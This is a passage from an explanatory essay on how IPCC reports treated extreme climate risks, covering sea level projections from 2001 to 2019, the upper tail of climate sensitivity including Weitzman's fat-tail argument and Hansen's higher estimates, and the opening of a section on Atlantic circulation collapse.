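The upper end of the projected range fell by almost 0.3 metres between the 2001 and 2007 reports, even as observations were becoming more worrying. Garner and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the 2007 report's omission of changes in ice flow. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the 2001 range also left out changes in West Antarctica's ice flow. The IPCC says the two reports treated uncertainty differently, and that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had used the 2007 method. The midpoints of the two sets of projections differ by less than 10%.

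### The authors' defence and the critics' reply

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticized the decision within months in *The Limits of Consensus*. In passages reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they object that readers would focus on the 2007 Summary's main numbers and miss the caveats. Those numbers, they argue, made the uncertainty look smaller than in 2001, even though the failure of the models should have made it larger. They add that the 2001 Summary had given a number for West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100, while the 2007 Summary did not mention West Antarctica at all.

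Five Fourth Assessment authors, including Susan Solomon and Richard Alley, replied to the critics in *Science* in January 2008. *A closer look at the IPCC report* called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. It cited the Summary's written warnings about ice flow. In later interviews, Solomon, Alley and Jonathan Gregory said the decision was the best judgment possible with the information they had.

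Garner and colleagues found no new projections of global sea level published between the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports, although many papers examined individual causes of sea level rise. The IPCC is not allowed to do its own research, so it had little to assess. New methods that produced higher projections were published too late for the 2007 report's deadline, though its writing team had seen some of the results.

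The critics' reply, which eScienceNews (2015) reposted, focused on presentation. They argued that a number in a prominent table carries more weight than a qualification in the text, and that people were already quoting 59 cm without the qualification. They wanted the IPCC to use evidence from past climates, simple methods based on observations, and formal surveys of experts, and to stop highlighting models that had failed to match the measurements. They were not asking it to do new research. Three of the four critics had helped write the Fourth Assessment.

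A climate scientist interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who plays down the danger of rising seas and was citing the range as if it were the full story. The interviewee complained that the IPCC had put its warning "somewhere else in the report". That isn't quite fair, since the exclusion is in the column heading. But readers couldn't tell from the heading how much the exclusion might matter. The figure that gave some idea, the extra 0.1 to 0.2 metres, was in the text, not the table.

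Nobody has shown that pressure to agree caused the omission. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and read the drafting documents. They concluded that new data were the main cause, and that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made things worse. In long excerpts reprinted in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), they report that their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This is a problem for the least-drama thesis, which the three researchers and Brysse based partly on this case. Judith Curry, a climatologist who often criticises the IPCC, saw no misconduct and blamed overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed.

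O'Reilly and colleagues' best argument against the sea level team is that other teams in the same assessment handled similar ignorance differently, so the IPCC's rules did allow a wide, poorly supported range. Working Group II gave a range of possible long-term ice sheet contributions to sea level and stated its confidence in that range. The climate sensitivity team reported the full spread of divergent estimates.

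### The correction in 2013 and 2019

Higher projections soon followed. By 2010 four broad assessments, including one for the Dutch government's Delta Commission, had concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists. Several of the new papers used semi-empirical models, which leave out the physics of the ice. In these models the sea rises at a rate proportional to the warming, as Rahmstorf (2010) explains in *A new view on sea level rise*. The formula is rate = a × (T − T₀), where T is the global temperature, T₀ is the temperature at which sea level would be stable, and a is a constant estimated from past records. If the sea rises 3.4 mm a year at one degree above T₀, it rises about 10 mm a year at three degrees above.

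Such models produced anything from 0.17 to 2.05 metres by 2100. Their weakness is that they assume the relationship of the past century or two will still hold when the ice sheets, rather than ocean warming and mountain glaciers, cause most of the rise. The Fifth Assessment gave these models low confidence. But it did add faster ice flow to its own calculation, which is the main reason the range went up. For the highest emissions scenario, it projected a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. If parts of the Antarctic ice sheet resting below sea level began to collapse, it said, the sea could rise further, though by no more than "several tenths of a metre" this century. It gave that limit medium confidence.

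The Fifth Assessment guarded against overconfidence in its sea level projections. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022) explain in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* that it called the range covering 90% of the model results only "likely", to allow for faults that the models shared.

Garner and colleagues nevertheless see a tendency to err on the side of least drama in the IPCC's projections, because most individual studies of high emissions have higher upper estimates. They acknowledge that much of this gap comes from differing definitions. The top of the IPCC's likely range is about the 83rd percentile, while many studies report the 95th. A better comparison is a 2014 survey they cite, in which most experts expected sea level rise by 2100 to exceed the Fifth Assessment's likely range.

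The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean and cryosphere (the frozen parts of the Earth) changed only one component of the 2013 sea level projections, Antarctic ice flow. The 2013 figure for this component was the same under every emissions scenario. The 2019 report replaced it with model results that vary with emissions, which lowered the total slightly for low emissions and raised it by about 10 cm for high ones. The upper end of the likely range for the highest scenario reached 1.1 metres. *IPCC Projections of 2100 Sea-level Rise May Be Too Conservative*, by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, a campaigning group, then described 1.1 metres as the "maximum projected" rise. That people who follow the subject professionally took the top of a likely range for a maximum suggests the critics of 2007 were right to worry about how others would read it.

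### Asking experts, and testing them first

Where models fail, researchers can turn to ice-sheet experts through a method called structured expert judgment. Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate of the quantity. The experts also answer test questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers. Experts get more weight in the combined result if their ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should and are not uselessly wide.

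The weighting can greatly change the estimated probability of an extreme outcome. Suppose one expert puts the chance of more than a metre of sea level rise at 1% and another puts it at 8%. Weighting them equally gives 4.5%. If the first expert did badly on the test questions and gets a weight of one tenth, the combined estimate is 7.3%. If the second expert did badly and gets that weight instead, it is 1.7%.

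The Fifth Assessment did not use an available estimate of this kind for the ice sheets, because no other evidence supported it and nobody had recorded how the experts had reasoned. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues published a larger exercise with 22 experts. Their combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100 with 2 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5 °C of warming, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Including ocean expansion and glaciers raised that 5% threshold to more than 2 metres.

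These figures are far above the "several tenths of a metre" of 2013, but they are not an independent measurement of the danger, because the experts had read the same papers, including some alarming ones that were later revised. Experts who are well calibrated on questions with known answers may also misjudge a collapse that nobody has observed. The study does establish that informed specialists took seriously a contribution of well over a metre, which readers could not have guessed from a likely range. The 2019 IPCC report suggested that planners with little tolerance for risk might use such numbers.

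### Ice cliffs, from 2016 to 2024

Robert DeConto and David Pollard published the most alarming of those papers in 2016. They added the collapse of ice cliffs and the break-up of ice shelves by meltwater to a model of Antarctica, and tuned it to match high sea levels in past warm periods. In the model, with unabated emissions, Antarctica alone raised sea level by more than a metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500.

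The 2019 report kept these results out of its main projections because, according to Slangen and colleagues, the model had too much surface melting, which made the timing and size of the ice loss uncertain. The same year, Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the simulations and found that the model could match ancient sea levels without any cliff collapse. In 2021, DeConto, Pollard and others published a revision with an improved treatment of the climate. Under very high emissions, the median projection for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 fell to about a third of a metre, although projected losses after 2100 were still very large.

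More recent work casts doubt on the mechanism itself. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues studied Thwaites, a Florida-sized glacier where many glaciologists think a West Antarctic collapse is most likely to begin. They added a rule for cliff failure, based on fracture physics, to three ice sheet models and then removed all the floating ice at once. None of the models produced runaway cliff collapse this century. Without its shelf the glacier flowed faster and stretched, which thinned the front and lowered the cliff before it could fail. Thwaites can still retreat through the older mechanism, in which the grounding line moves back to where the bed is deeper and the ice is thicker, and the result provides little evidence about later centuries.

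The IPCC's decision to hold back the ice-cliff results in 2019 looks sensible in hindsight. Had the IPCC adopted the 2016 median, it would have had to cut Antarctica's projected contribution to sea level rise by roughly two thirds within a few years. But this doesn't excuse the 2007 omission, which concerned the ordinary acceleration of glaciers that scientists were already measuring.

### Checking old projections against satellites

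Satellites have measured sea level for more than thirty years, long enough to test projections from the 1990s. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf did so in 2025. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's 1996 assessment projected a most likely rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and that the sea rose by 9 cm. But the assessment underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Since the projected total was only about 1 cm too low, the estimates of the other contributions must together have been about 1 cm too high.

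The two errors largely cancelled, but they may not cancel again. Ocean expansion and mountain glaciers respond fairly steadily to warming, but an unstable ice sheet could lose ice much faster later in the century. A projection of total sea level rise can therefore be accurate for thirty years and still be badly wrong about 2100.

Church (2013) found that models came within 20% of the observed rise in sea level on average, and within about 10% once researchers added the ice sheet losses measured since 1993. About half of the models' shortfall was therefore ice sheet loss that they had not simulated.

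The projections made after the correction have been more accurate. Slangen and colleagues compared the Fifth Assessment's projections, which start in 2007, with measurements up to 2018. The total rise was close to the centre of the projected range, as were the contributions from Greenland and Antarctica. Several of these researchers had helped write the IPCC chapters, but Camargo also found good agreement over 96% of the ocean's area in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*. If anything, the regional projections overestimated the rise from added water.

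A 2020 study fits less well with this. Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson, in *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*, summarise its finding that the ice sheets added 12.3 mm to sea level between 2007 and 2017, in line with the Fifth Assessment's most pessimistic projections. The two comparisons used different estimates of ice loss and slightly different years. Over a single decade, a difference of a few tenths of a millimetre a year can determine whether ice loss falls near the middle of a projected range or at its edge, so neither result settles how the ice will behave for the rest of the century.

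### Which charge holds

The Fourth Assessment did leave a dangerous process out of its numerical projections. It disclosed the omission where policymakers could see it, so the fault was more in quantification than in candour. The criticism that the central projection was too low holds for the ice sheet contribution projected in 1996, but only weakly for total sea level rise. Measurements so far do not support that criticism of the Fifth Assessment.

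The Fourth Assessment Report stated that it could not give an upper bound for sea level rise, but it printed 0.59 metres where readers look for one, so whether the bound was too low depends on the reader. Later reports raised the top of the likely range to around a metre, and the Sixth Assessment added a storyline, outside that range, in which the rise approaches 2 metres. Those changes show that the 2007 figure was a poor guide to the worst case, though no measurement can yet show that the worst case is probable. The complaint that ice flow received too little space is the weakest of the four, since the Summary devoted several sentences to it. But the table needed one more figure. Calculations for the report had already shown that faster flow could raise the top of the range to 0.79 metres, and including that number would have required no new science and no agreement about West Antarctica's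 future.

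## The upper tail of climate sensitivity

Although the IPCC left the most dangerous process out of its 2007 sea level range, it repeatedly acknowledged that it could not exclude very high values of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists argued openly for decades about how high sensitivity might be. Newer evidence has made very high values look less probable, though James Hansen and several colleagues think the IPCC's current best estimate is much too low.

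### Why the estimates lean high

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight, and clouds change too. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, combine these feedbacks in a single number, f, which is the share of the final warming that the feedbacks cause. Sensitivity is then

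S = S₀ / (1 − f)

where S₀ is the 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks.

| Feedback f | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 3.0 °C |
| 0.7 | 4.0 °C |
| 0.8 | 6.0 °C |

Each step in f is the same size, but the steps in S grow from 0.6 to 1 to 2 °C. If f is 0.7, give or take 0.1, sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 °C. Even if scientists are as likely to overestimate the feedbacks as to underestimate them, the distribution of sensitivity has a long upper tail.

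Roe and Baker illustrate this with a bell curve for f, centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate-model studies of feedbacks. This curve gives a median sensitivity of 3.4 °C, with about a 3% chance of less than 2 °C and about a 6% chance of more than 8 °C.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to shrink the tail. Hannart et al. (2009) replied that, on Roe and Baker's own assumptions, narrowing the spread in the feedback factor f narrows the spread in sensitivity almost proportionally. An example shows that both were partly right. If research halves the standard deviation of f from 0.2 to 0.1, and we ignore values of 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C barely changes, staying just under one in five. But the chance of a sensitivity above 8 °C drops from about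 12% to 2%, which is a large gain for anyone worried about catastrophe.

Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, found that estimates based on measured warming are skewed towards high values, as model-based estimates are. Scientists know fairly precisely how much the world has warmed, but the net forcing that caused the warming is much less certain because they don't know exactly how much cooling came from aerosol pollution. If aerosols cancelled most of the forcing from greenhouse gases, a small net forcing produced all the observed warming, and the climate must be very sensitive. From the observations available in 2011, Roe and Armour calculated a median sensitivity of 3.0 °C and a 5% chance of more than 12.1 °C.

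A second formula connects sensitivity to a particular amount of carbon dioxide. The concentration before industrialisation was about 280 parts per million (ppm), according to Scientific American's *Earth Reacts to Greenhouse Gases More Strongly Than We Thought*, and each doubling adds roughly the same warming:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

A carbon dioxide concentration of 700 ppm is 1.32 doublings above the preindustrial level. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, that gives 4.0 °C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone. Warming of 6 °C at the same concentration requires a sensitivity just above 4.5 °C, so the probability that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C matters a great deal.

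### The ranges from 1979 to 2013

The first widely used range came from a US National Research Council committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney, and it lasted remarkably well.

| Assessment | Range for sensitivity | Probability attached | Higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report (1979) | 1.5–4.5 °C | None | No probability given |
| Fourth (2007) | 2–4.5 °C | At least 66% | Could not exclude values well above 4.5 °C |
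| Fifth (2013) | 1.5–4.5 °C | At least 66% | At most 10% above 6 °C |
| Sixth (2021) | 2.5–4 °C | At least 66% | Could not rule out values above 5 °C |
| Sixth (2021), wider range | 2–5 °C | At least 90% | As above |

The upper end of the estimated range stayed at 4.5 °C for more than thirty years, which looks like the anchoring that Brysse and colleagues described. But the Fifth Assessment Report also allowed up to a one in ten chance of more than 6 °C, a much larger tail than one would expect from a committee determined to avoid drama.

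Some of the highest values came from climateprediction.net, an experiment that used volunteers' home computers to run thousands of versions of one climate model. Each version had slightly different settings for clouds and other processes that the model could not simulate directly. In the first results, which David Stainforth and colleagues published in 2005, a little under 5% of the versions had a sensitivity above 8 °C. Roe and Armour give 12.0 °C as the highest value in a later set of runs.

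This share of model versions depends on which settings the scientists chose to vary and how far. Versions that simulate past climates badly also count as much as those that simulate them well, so the share is not a probability. The experiment did show that a model could produce very high sensitivities without obviously absurd settings. To estimate how probable those values were, scientists had to test them against other evidence.

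### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the economics of fat tails

In 2009, when estimates of climate sensitivity still had a wide upper tail, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the tail could dominate the economics of climate policy. Economists usually weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the expected loss from warming, but Weitzman thought the expected loss might be infinite.

Weitzman argued that because catastrophic warming has no track record, economists have to infer its probability from limited data. This leaves a fat tail, in which the probability of ever larger warming declines only slowly. He added a standard assumption about welfare, that losing a given amount of income hurts people more the poorer they already are. In the usual formulas, this harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite.

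At extreme values, the probability density in Roe and Baker's curve falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the warming. If damage rises with the square of the warming, the two effects cancel, and each extra degree adds about the same amount to the expected loss, even beyond 100 °C. The expected loss therefore has no upper limit.

Weitzman meant that an economist has to cut off the tail somewhere or limit how bad an outcome can be. That choice is hard to justify, and it may affect the answer more than the discount rate or the best estimate of sensitivity does. Nobody thinks the Earth could warm by 200 °C, and Weitzman didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions.

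William Nordhaus, who built the most widely used economic model of climate change, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to extreme losses strong enough for the sum to diverge. Such strong aversion implies that society would pay almost any price to remove a minute chance of ruin. To be consistent, society would have to do the same for asteroids and every other conceivable catastrophe, and would have no way to choose among them. Nordhaus also noted that governments can learn and change course. In his model, a catastrophe required high sensitivity, steeply rising damage and a failure of policy together.

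Nordhaus's reply rules out the infinite loss, but a finite tail can still account for much of the expected loss. In the invented case in the first section, a 1% chance of catastrophe accounted for 43% of it. How much a policymaker should worry then depends on how fat the tail is, how damage rises with temperature and whether there would be time to react. Roe and Armour give Nordhaus some support on the last point. They note that very high warming, if it comes, takes the longest to develop, possibly thousands of years, and argue that the tail's exact shape matters less than the damage expected this century. But slow warming gives people time to adapt only if they recognise the danger before emitting the carbon dioxide that causes it.

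### How the tail became thinner

Roe and Armour expected progress on the tail to come from combining different kinds of evidence. In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues did this in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, which combined evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, from the warming since the nineteenth century, and from climates of the distant past, both colder and warmer than today's.

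For each possible sensitivity, they assessed how well it explained each kind of evidence, then multiplied the results. Suppose that each of three independent lines of evidence fits a sensitivity of 3 °C twice as well as one of 5 °C. Together, the three lines favour 3 °C by eight to one, though none is strong alone. If two of them share a hidden error and so amount to one line, the odds are only four to one.

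The main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Sherwood and colleagues also spelled out what would have to be true for sensitivity to exceed 4.5 °C:

- Clouds would have to amplify warming more than satellites and detailed cloud models suggest.
- Aerosols would have to have hidden warming near the upper end of what is plausible, or the recent pattern of ocean warming would have to have held back a good deal of warming that is still to come.
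- Dust and ice sheets would have to have cooled the last ice age much less than expected, or feedbacks would have to be much weaker in cold climates than today.

Each is possible, but a very high sensitivity requires all of them. The ice age is the strongest evidence against such a high sensitivity, because an Earth that sensitive should have been colder than it appears to have been.

The most worrying uncertainty is the pattern of ocean warming. In recent decades, cool parts of the Pacific have warmed little or not at all, which has encouraged clouds that reflect sunlight. If this pattern fades, warming could speed up. The pattern could also bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. When Sherwood and colleagues tested this using only the feedback and historical evidence, the top of the 90% range rose from 6.9 to 7.4 °C, a fairly small change.

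They also tested how much their result depended on their evidence and assumptions. Dropping any one set of observations (recent warming, past warm climates or past cold ones) raised the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded to at most 5.1 °C. Allowing for surprises in the individual lines of evidence raised it to 4.9 °C. Among the tests they considered plausible, the largest effect came from changing the prior, the assumption about which sensitivities are probable before looking at the evidence. Treating all values as equally probable raised the 5% threshold to 5.7 °C. They reproduced roughly the Fifth Assessment's tail, a one in ten chance of more than about 6 °C, only when they made that assumption and also discarded all the evidence on individual feedbacks.

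A separate geological estimate supports this. *A tighter constraint on Earth-system sensitivity from long-term temperature and carbon-cycle observations* (2021) estimates Earth-system sensitivity, a related quantity that includes slower feedbacks. It puts the chance of a value above 6 °C at 0.1%, compared with 16% in an earlier study of the same kind.

### How the Sixth Assessment set its limits

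The IPCC's 2021 range of 2 to 5 °C comes from a chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*. Four of the 25 scientists who wrote the 2020 study, including Piers Forster, were also among the chapter's lead authors, so the chapter is not an independent check on that study. The chapter added a fourth line of evidence, called emergent constraints. Researchers find a measurable quantity, such as warming since the 1970s, that varies with sensitivity across climate models, and then use its observed value to narrow the range.

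| Line of evidence | Best estimate | Value with about a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of feedbacks | 3.4 °C | 7.7 °C |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.5–3.5 °C | No limit given |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 °C | 8 °C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 °C | 5 °C |
| All combined | 3 °C | 5 °C |

The upper limit of 5 °C therefore matches the one from emergent constraints, the newest and least tested method. This is less alarming because the other three lines of evidence, combined statistically, give a limit close to 5 °C without it, as Forster and colleagues point out. They had also already widened the estimate from emergent constraints to allow for unknown errors.

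Much of the evidence did not directly constrain the 4 °C limit on the likely range, so the limit was set about halfway between the best estimate of 3 °C and the upper limit of 5 °C. This is reasonable enough, but it means that 4 °C is not a precisely measured boundary.

The chapter also corrects an error in the Fifth Assessment, which used warming since the nineteenth century to help limit high sensitivities. Forster and colleagues concluded that this warming cannot limit them alone, because feedbacks may strengthen as the pattern of ocean warming changes. Their estimate of the upper tail was still smaller than the Fifth Assessment's.

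The chapter concluded that the combined result did not need to be described in terms of deep uncertainty, because all the lines of evidence were unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. This is the most debatable step in the chapter. But it gave only medium confidence to the 5 °C upper limit, and the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* told policymakers that warming well above the very likely range "cannot be ruled out".

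### Models that ran too hot

The climate models prepared for the Sixth Assessment complicated the work because, as a group, they had higher sensitivities than the previous generation, and several exceeded 5 °C. Part of the increase came from correcting known faults in how the models simulated clouds that contain both ice and liquid water. In some models, the corrected clouds amplified warming more.

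A simple average of these models would have projected more warming. Forster and colleagues in effect gave the hottest models less weight. They left the models' own sensitivities out of the evidence, and they adjusted the simpler models behind the Sixth Assessment's temperature projections to fit the assessed range.

The IPCC seems to have discarded the highest estimates of climate sensitivity because the models behind them did poorly in tests, not because the estimates were alarming. Most models with a sensitivity above 5 °C simulated more warming since the 1970s than was observed. The few that scientists had used to simulate the last ice age and two warm periods in the distant past all failed to match the temperatures of those periods. Forster and colleagues applied the same tests to models below 2 °C, and one of these also did poorly in past climates. They refused to dismiss any model for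 its sensitivity alone, and recommended the high-sensitivity models for studying tail risk.

Caution may also enter more subtly, when modelling groups adjust or abandon a model version that gives strange results before anyone publishes it. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that this can change a model's sensitivity, intentionally or not. They also note that in earlier assessments the spread among models was narrower than the assessed very likely range, so projections based on those models may have understated the uncertainty. Any bias towards mildness was probably stronger in those projections than in the 2021 range.

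### The 18% figure

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called for more research on catastrophic warming and wrote that there "remains an 18% probability" of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C. They cited the Sixth Assessment's physical science volume, but the part of it that combines the evidence on sensitivity gives no probability for values above 4.5 °C.

The 18% figure matches one in the 2020 study by Sherwood and colleagues, which Kemp and colleagues cite two sentences earlier. Sherwood and colleagues put the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C at 7% in their main calculation and "up to" 18% across their plausible tests. The 18% evidently comes from the test in which all sensitivities start out equally probable. Kemp and colleagues thus presented the top of a range as a single estimate and attributed it to the wrong report.

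The Sixth Assessment's ranges leave some room for interpretation. The even split assumed in the first section would put the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C at around 10%, which is still a serious risk. But 18% is more than two and a half times the 7% in the main calculation, and using it would overstate an expected loss that depends mostly on the tail by nearly the same factor.

Kemp and colleagues' claim that high values are more probable than equally extreme low ones is better supported, since Sherwood and colleagues also found this. They also raise a danger that a single value of sensitivity can't capture. In one set of simulations, decks of low cloud over the oceans broke up at very high carbon dioxide concentrations, adding about 8 °C of warming. Forster and colleagues mention such proposed instabilities but say that the temperature record of the past 65 million years contains no evidence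 of unforced instabilities that large, with one possible exception about 56 million years ago, when the Earth was already far hotter than today. This record makes an abrupt jump less plausible, but it is weaker evidence about a world that warms as fast as ours.

### Hansen's case for a higher value

Hansen and Kharecha (2025) were not persuaded by the narrower range. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, they said they were more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially above 3 °C, and they blamed the IPCC's low estimate on too much reliance on global climate models. That criticism fits the reports up to 2001, when models were the main evidence, better than it fits the Sixth Assessment. The Sixth Assessment excluded the models' sensitivity values from its estimate, though it still used models to interpret every line of evidence.

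Hansen's estimate of climate sensitivity has risen since 2013. In *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2013) estimated it at 3 ± 1 °C using evidence from the last ice age, but warned that ice-age temperature was poorly known. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) put it at 4 to 5 °C on four grounds.

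Hansen's first and best argument is that the ice age was colder than people used to think, about 6 or 7 °C below the present interglacial period instead of 4 °C. If the forces that cooled the planet were the same size, the inferred sensitivity rises in proportion, so a cooling of 6 °C would turn an estimate of 3 °C into 4.5 °C. In the 2020 study, Sherwood and colleagues consider the same ice age the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C. They and Hansen disagree about how cold it was and how much of the cooling came from ice sheets and dust.

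Hansen's second argument concerns clouds. Satellites show that the Earth has reflected markedly less sunlight since 2000. Hansen and colleagues think that losses of sea ice and aerosols explain only a small part of this decline, and that the rest comes from a cloud feedback strong enough to imply a climate sensitivity of at least 4 °C. But Sherwood and colleagues caution that scientists do not yet understand well how clouds' response to short-term variations relates to their response to long-term warming. Other cloud evidence favours the IPCC's estimate. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, studied how much of the world's cloud is ice.

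A third argument for high climate sensitivity is based on the last time ice reached the equator, some 600 million years ago. The Sun was only about 6% dimmer than today, an effect comparable to halving carbon dioxide three times, so the climate must have been sensitive for the planet to freeze. However, feedbacks change with the climate, so the sensitivity of a planet close to freezing over is weak evidence for the sensitivity of one that is losing its ice.

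The last argument, which is central to the dispute over recent warming, is about aerosols. In the IPCC's best estimate, aerosol cooling stayed nearly constant from 1970 to 2005. Hansen and colleagues think it grew by about 0.5 watts per square metre because pollution spread to cleaner regions, where it affects clouds more. Greenhouse gases were adding about 0.45 watts per square metre each decade, and growing aerosol cooling would have cut the net increase to about 0.3. For this smaller increase to produce the observed warming, sensitivity would have to be 50% higher, at 4.5 °C. The reasoning is sound, but nobody measured the aerosol effect over those decades. Forster and colleagues also report that several high-sensitivity models with strong aerosol cooling failed to reproduce the observed course of surface warming and ocean heat uptake.

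### Does faster warming settle it?

Warming seems to have sped up. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, discusses a study by Foster and Rahmstorf that found a statistically significant acceleration, whereas their similar 2011 study found none. The planet is also gaining heat faster. Forster and colleagues put Earth's energy imbalance at 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006 to 2018, and Hansen and colleagues report 1.58 for the 15 months to March 2026.

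Faster warming alone does not establish how sensitive the climate is. Countries have cleaned up air pollution, and shipping rules have cut sulphur emissions, which would have sped up warming at any sensitivity. Hansen and colleagues attribute at least a few tenths of a watt per square metre to the shipping cuts, while Forster and Zeke Hausfather calculated 0.079. A larger figure would support Hansen's view that aerosols cool the climate strongly, but it would also leave less of the recent warming for a stronger cloud feedback to explain.

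In Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025), the climate scientist Ken Caldeira warns against reading too much into a short trend. He compares Hansen's inference to the claim that slow warming between 1998 and 2012 proved a lasting "hiatus". The IPCC's record supports the warning. The Fifth Assessment lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 to 1.5 °C, partly because studies of observed warming had produced low estimates. The Sixth Assessment raised it to 2.5 °C after scientists understood why those estimates were low.

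In April 2026 Hansen and his colleagues forecast that the year would become the warmest on record, and presented this as a consequence of high sensitivity. In early June Hausfather put the chance of a record at 26.6%. Even if Hansen's forecast meant complete certainty, a record would favour it over Hausfather's by less than four to one. It would be even weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was also developing. Longer satellite records of clouds and better measurements of aerosols would be far more informative.

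If Hansen is right that sensitivity is 4.5 °C, carbon dioxide at 700 ppm would eventually warm the world by almost 6 °C instead of 4 °C. The IPCC's best estimate would be badly wrong, but 4.5 °C is still within its very likely range.

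## Atlantic circulation collapse and other tipping points

Climate sensitivity describes how much the whole planet warms, but some parts of the climate may not change in proportion to that warming. Once they pass a threshold, or tipping point, they reorganise, often abruptly or irreversibly. Apart from the ice sheets, the most disputed example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth.

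The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) has an average strength of about 17 million cubic metres of water a second (17 sverdrups) at 26.5° N, according to Keating's Carbon Brief explainer, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* Moored instruments have measured the flow there since 2004. Losing it could make north-west Europe colder even as the rest of the world warmed. In a 2025 simulation that combined a collapse with medium emissions, cold extremes approached −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo. A collapse would also push the tropical rain belt south and could weaken the African and Asian monsoons.

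### How salt could make the circulation collapse

In the far north Atlantic, surface water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and eventually sinks. Salt also makes the water denser, and the circulation carries much of that salt north. If the circulation slows, it brings less salt, so the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, sinks less readily and slows the circulation further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback.

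In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that this feedback can give a circulation two stable states. In a stripped-down version of the model, q is the strength of the circulation, and q = 1 is the strength it would have if only temperature differences drove it. Fresh water in the north reduces the strength by an amount s, so q = 1 − s. In a steady state the circulation must carry fresh water away as fast as it arrives. The supply F therefore satisfies

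F = q × s = q (1 − q)

| Freshwater supply F | Circulation strength q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| More than 0.25 | No steady northward flow |

In this model, the first 0.16 units of fresh water weaken the circulation by a fifth. Another 0.09 reduce it to half its original strength, and anything beyond that makes it collapse. Reducing the supply to 0.24 afterwards does not restore it, and a weak, reversed flow persists until almost all the added fresh water is gone.

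The real ocean also has winds, eddies and sea ice, and a collapse may not start with fresh water. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) describes one that starts with warmer air. Changes in heat flux are at least ten times larger than changes in freshwater flux over the areas where water mixes deeply in winter, even counting meltwater from Greenland. Warmer air takes less heat from the sea, so the deep mixing weakens and less of the dense water that drives the southward return flow reaches the deep western Atlantic. That flow weakens, and the salt feedback begins. There is also a second feedback, in which surface water becomes even fresher because it no longer mixes with the saltier water below.

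In climate models, deep mixing collapses within 20 to 30 years, but the deep circulation can take another 50 to 100 years to shut down. A shutdown could therefore already be unavoidable in 2080, even if the circulation still looks fairly strong in 2100.

### From "very unlikely" to "medium confidence"

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment (2007) reported that none of the models showed the Atlantic circulation collapsing by 2100. It judged a large abrupt transition this century "very unlikely" (a probability of at most 10%) and said it was too early to assess later centuries. NOAA's *SAP 3.4*, a US government synthesis on abrupt climate change, stated the same reasoning explicitly, noting that no comprehensive model projected a collapse and "therefore" judging one very unlikely.

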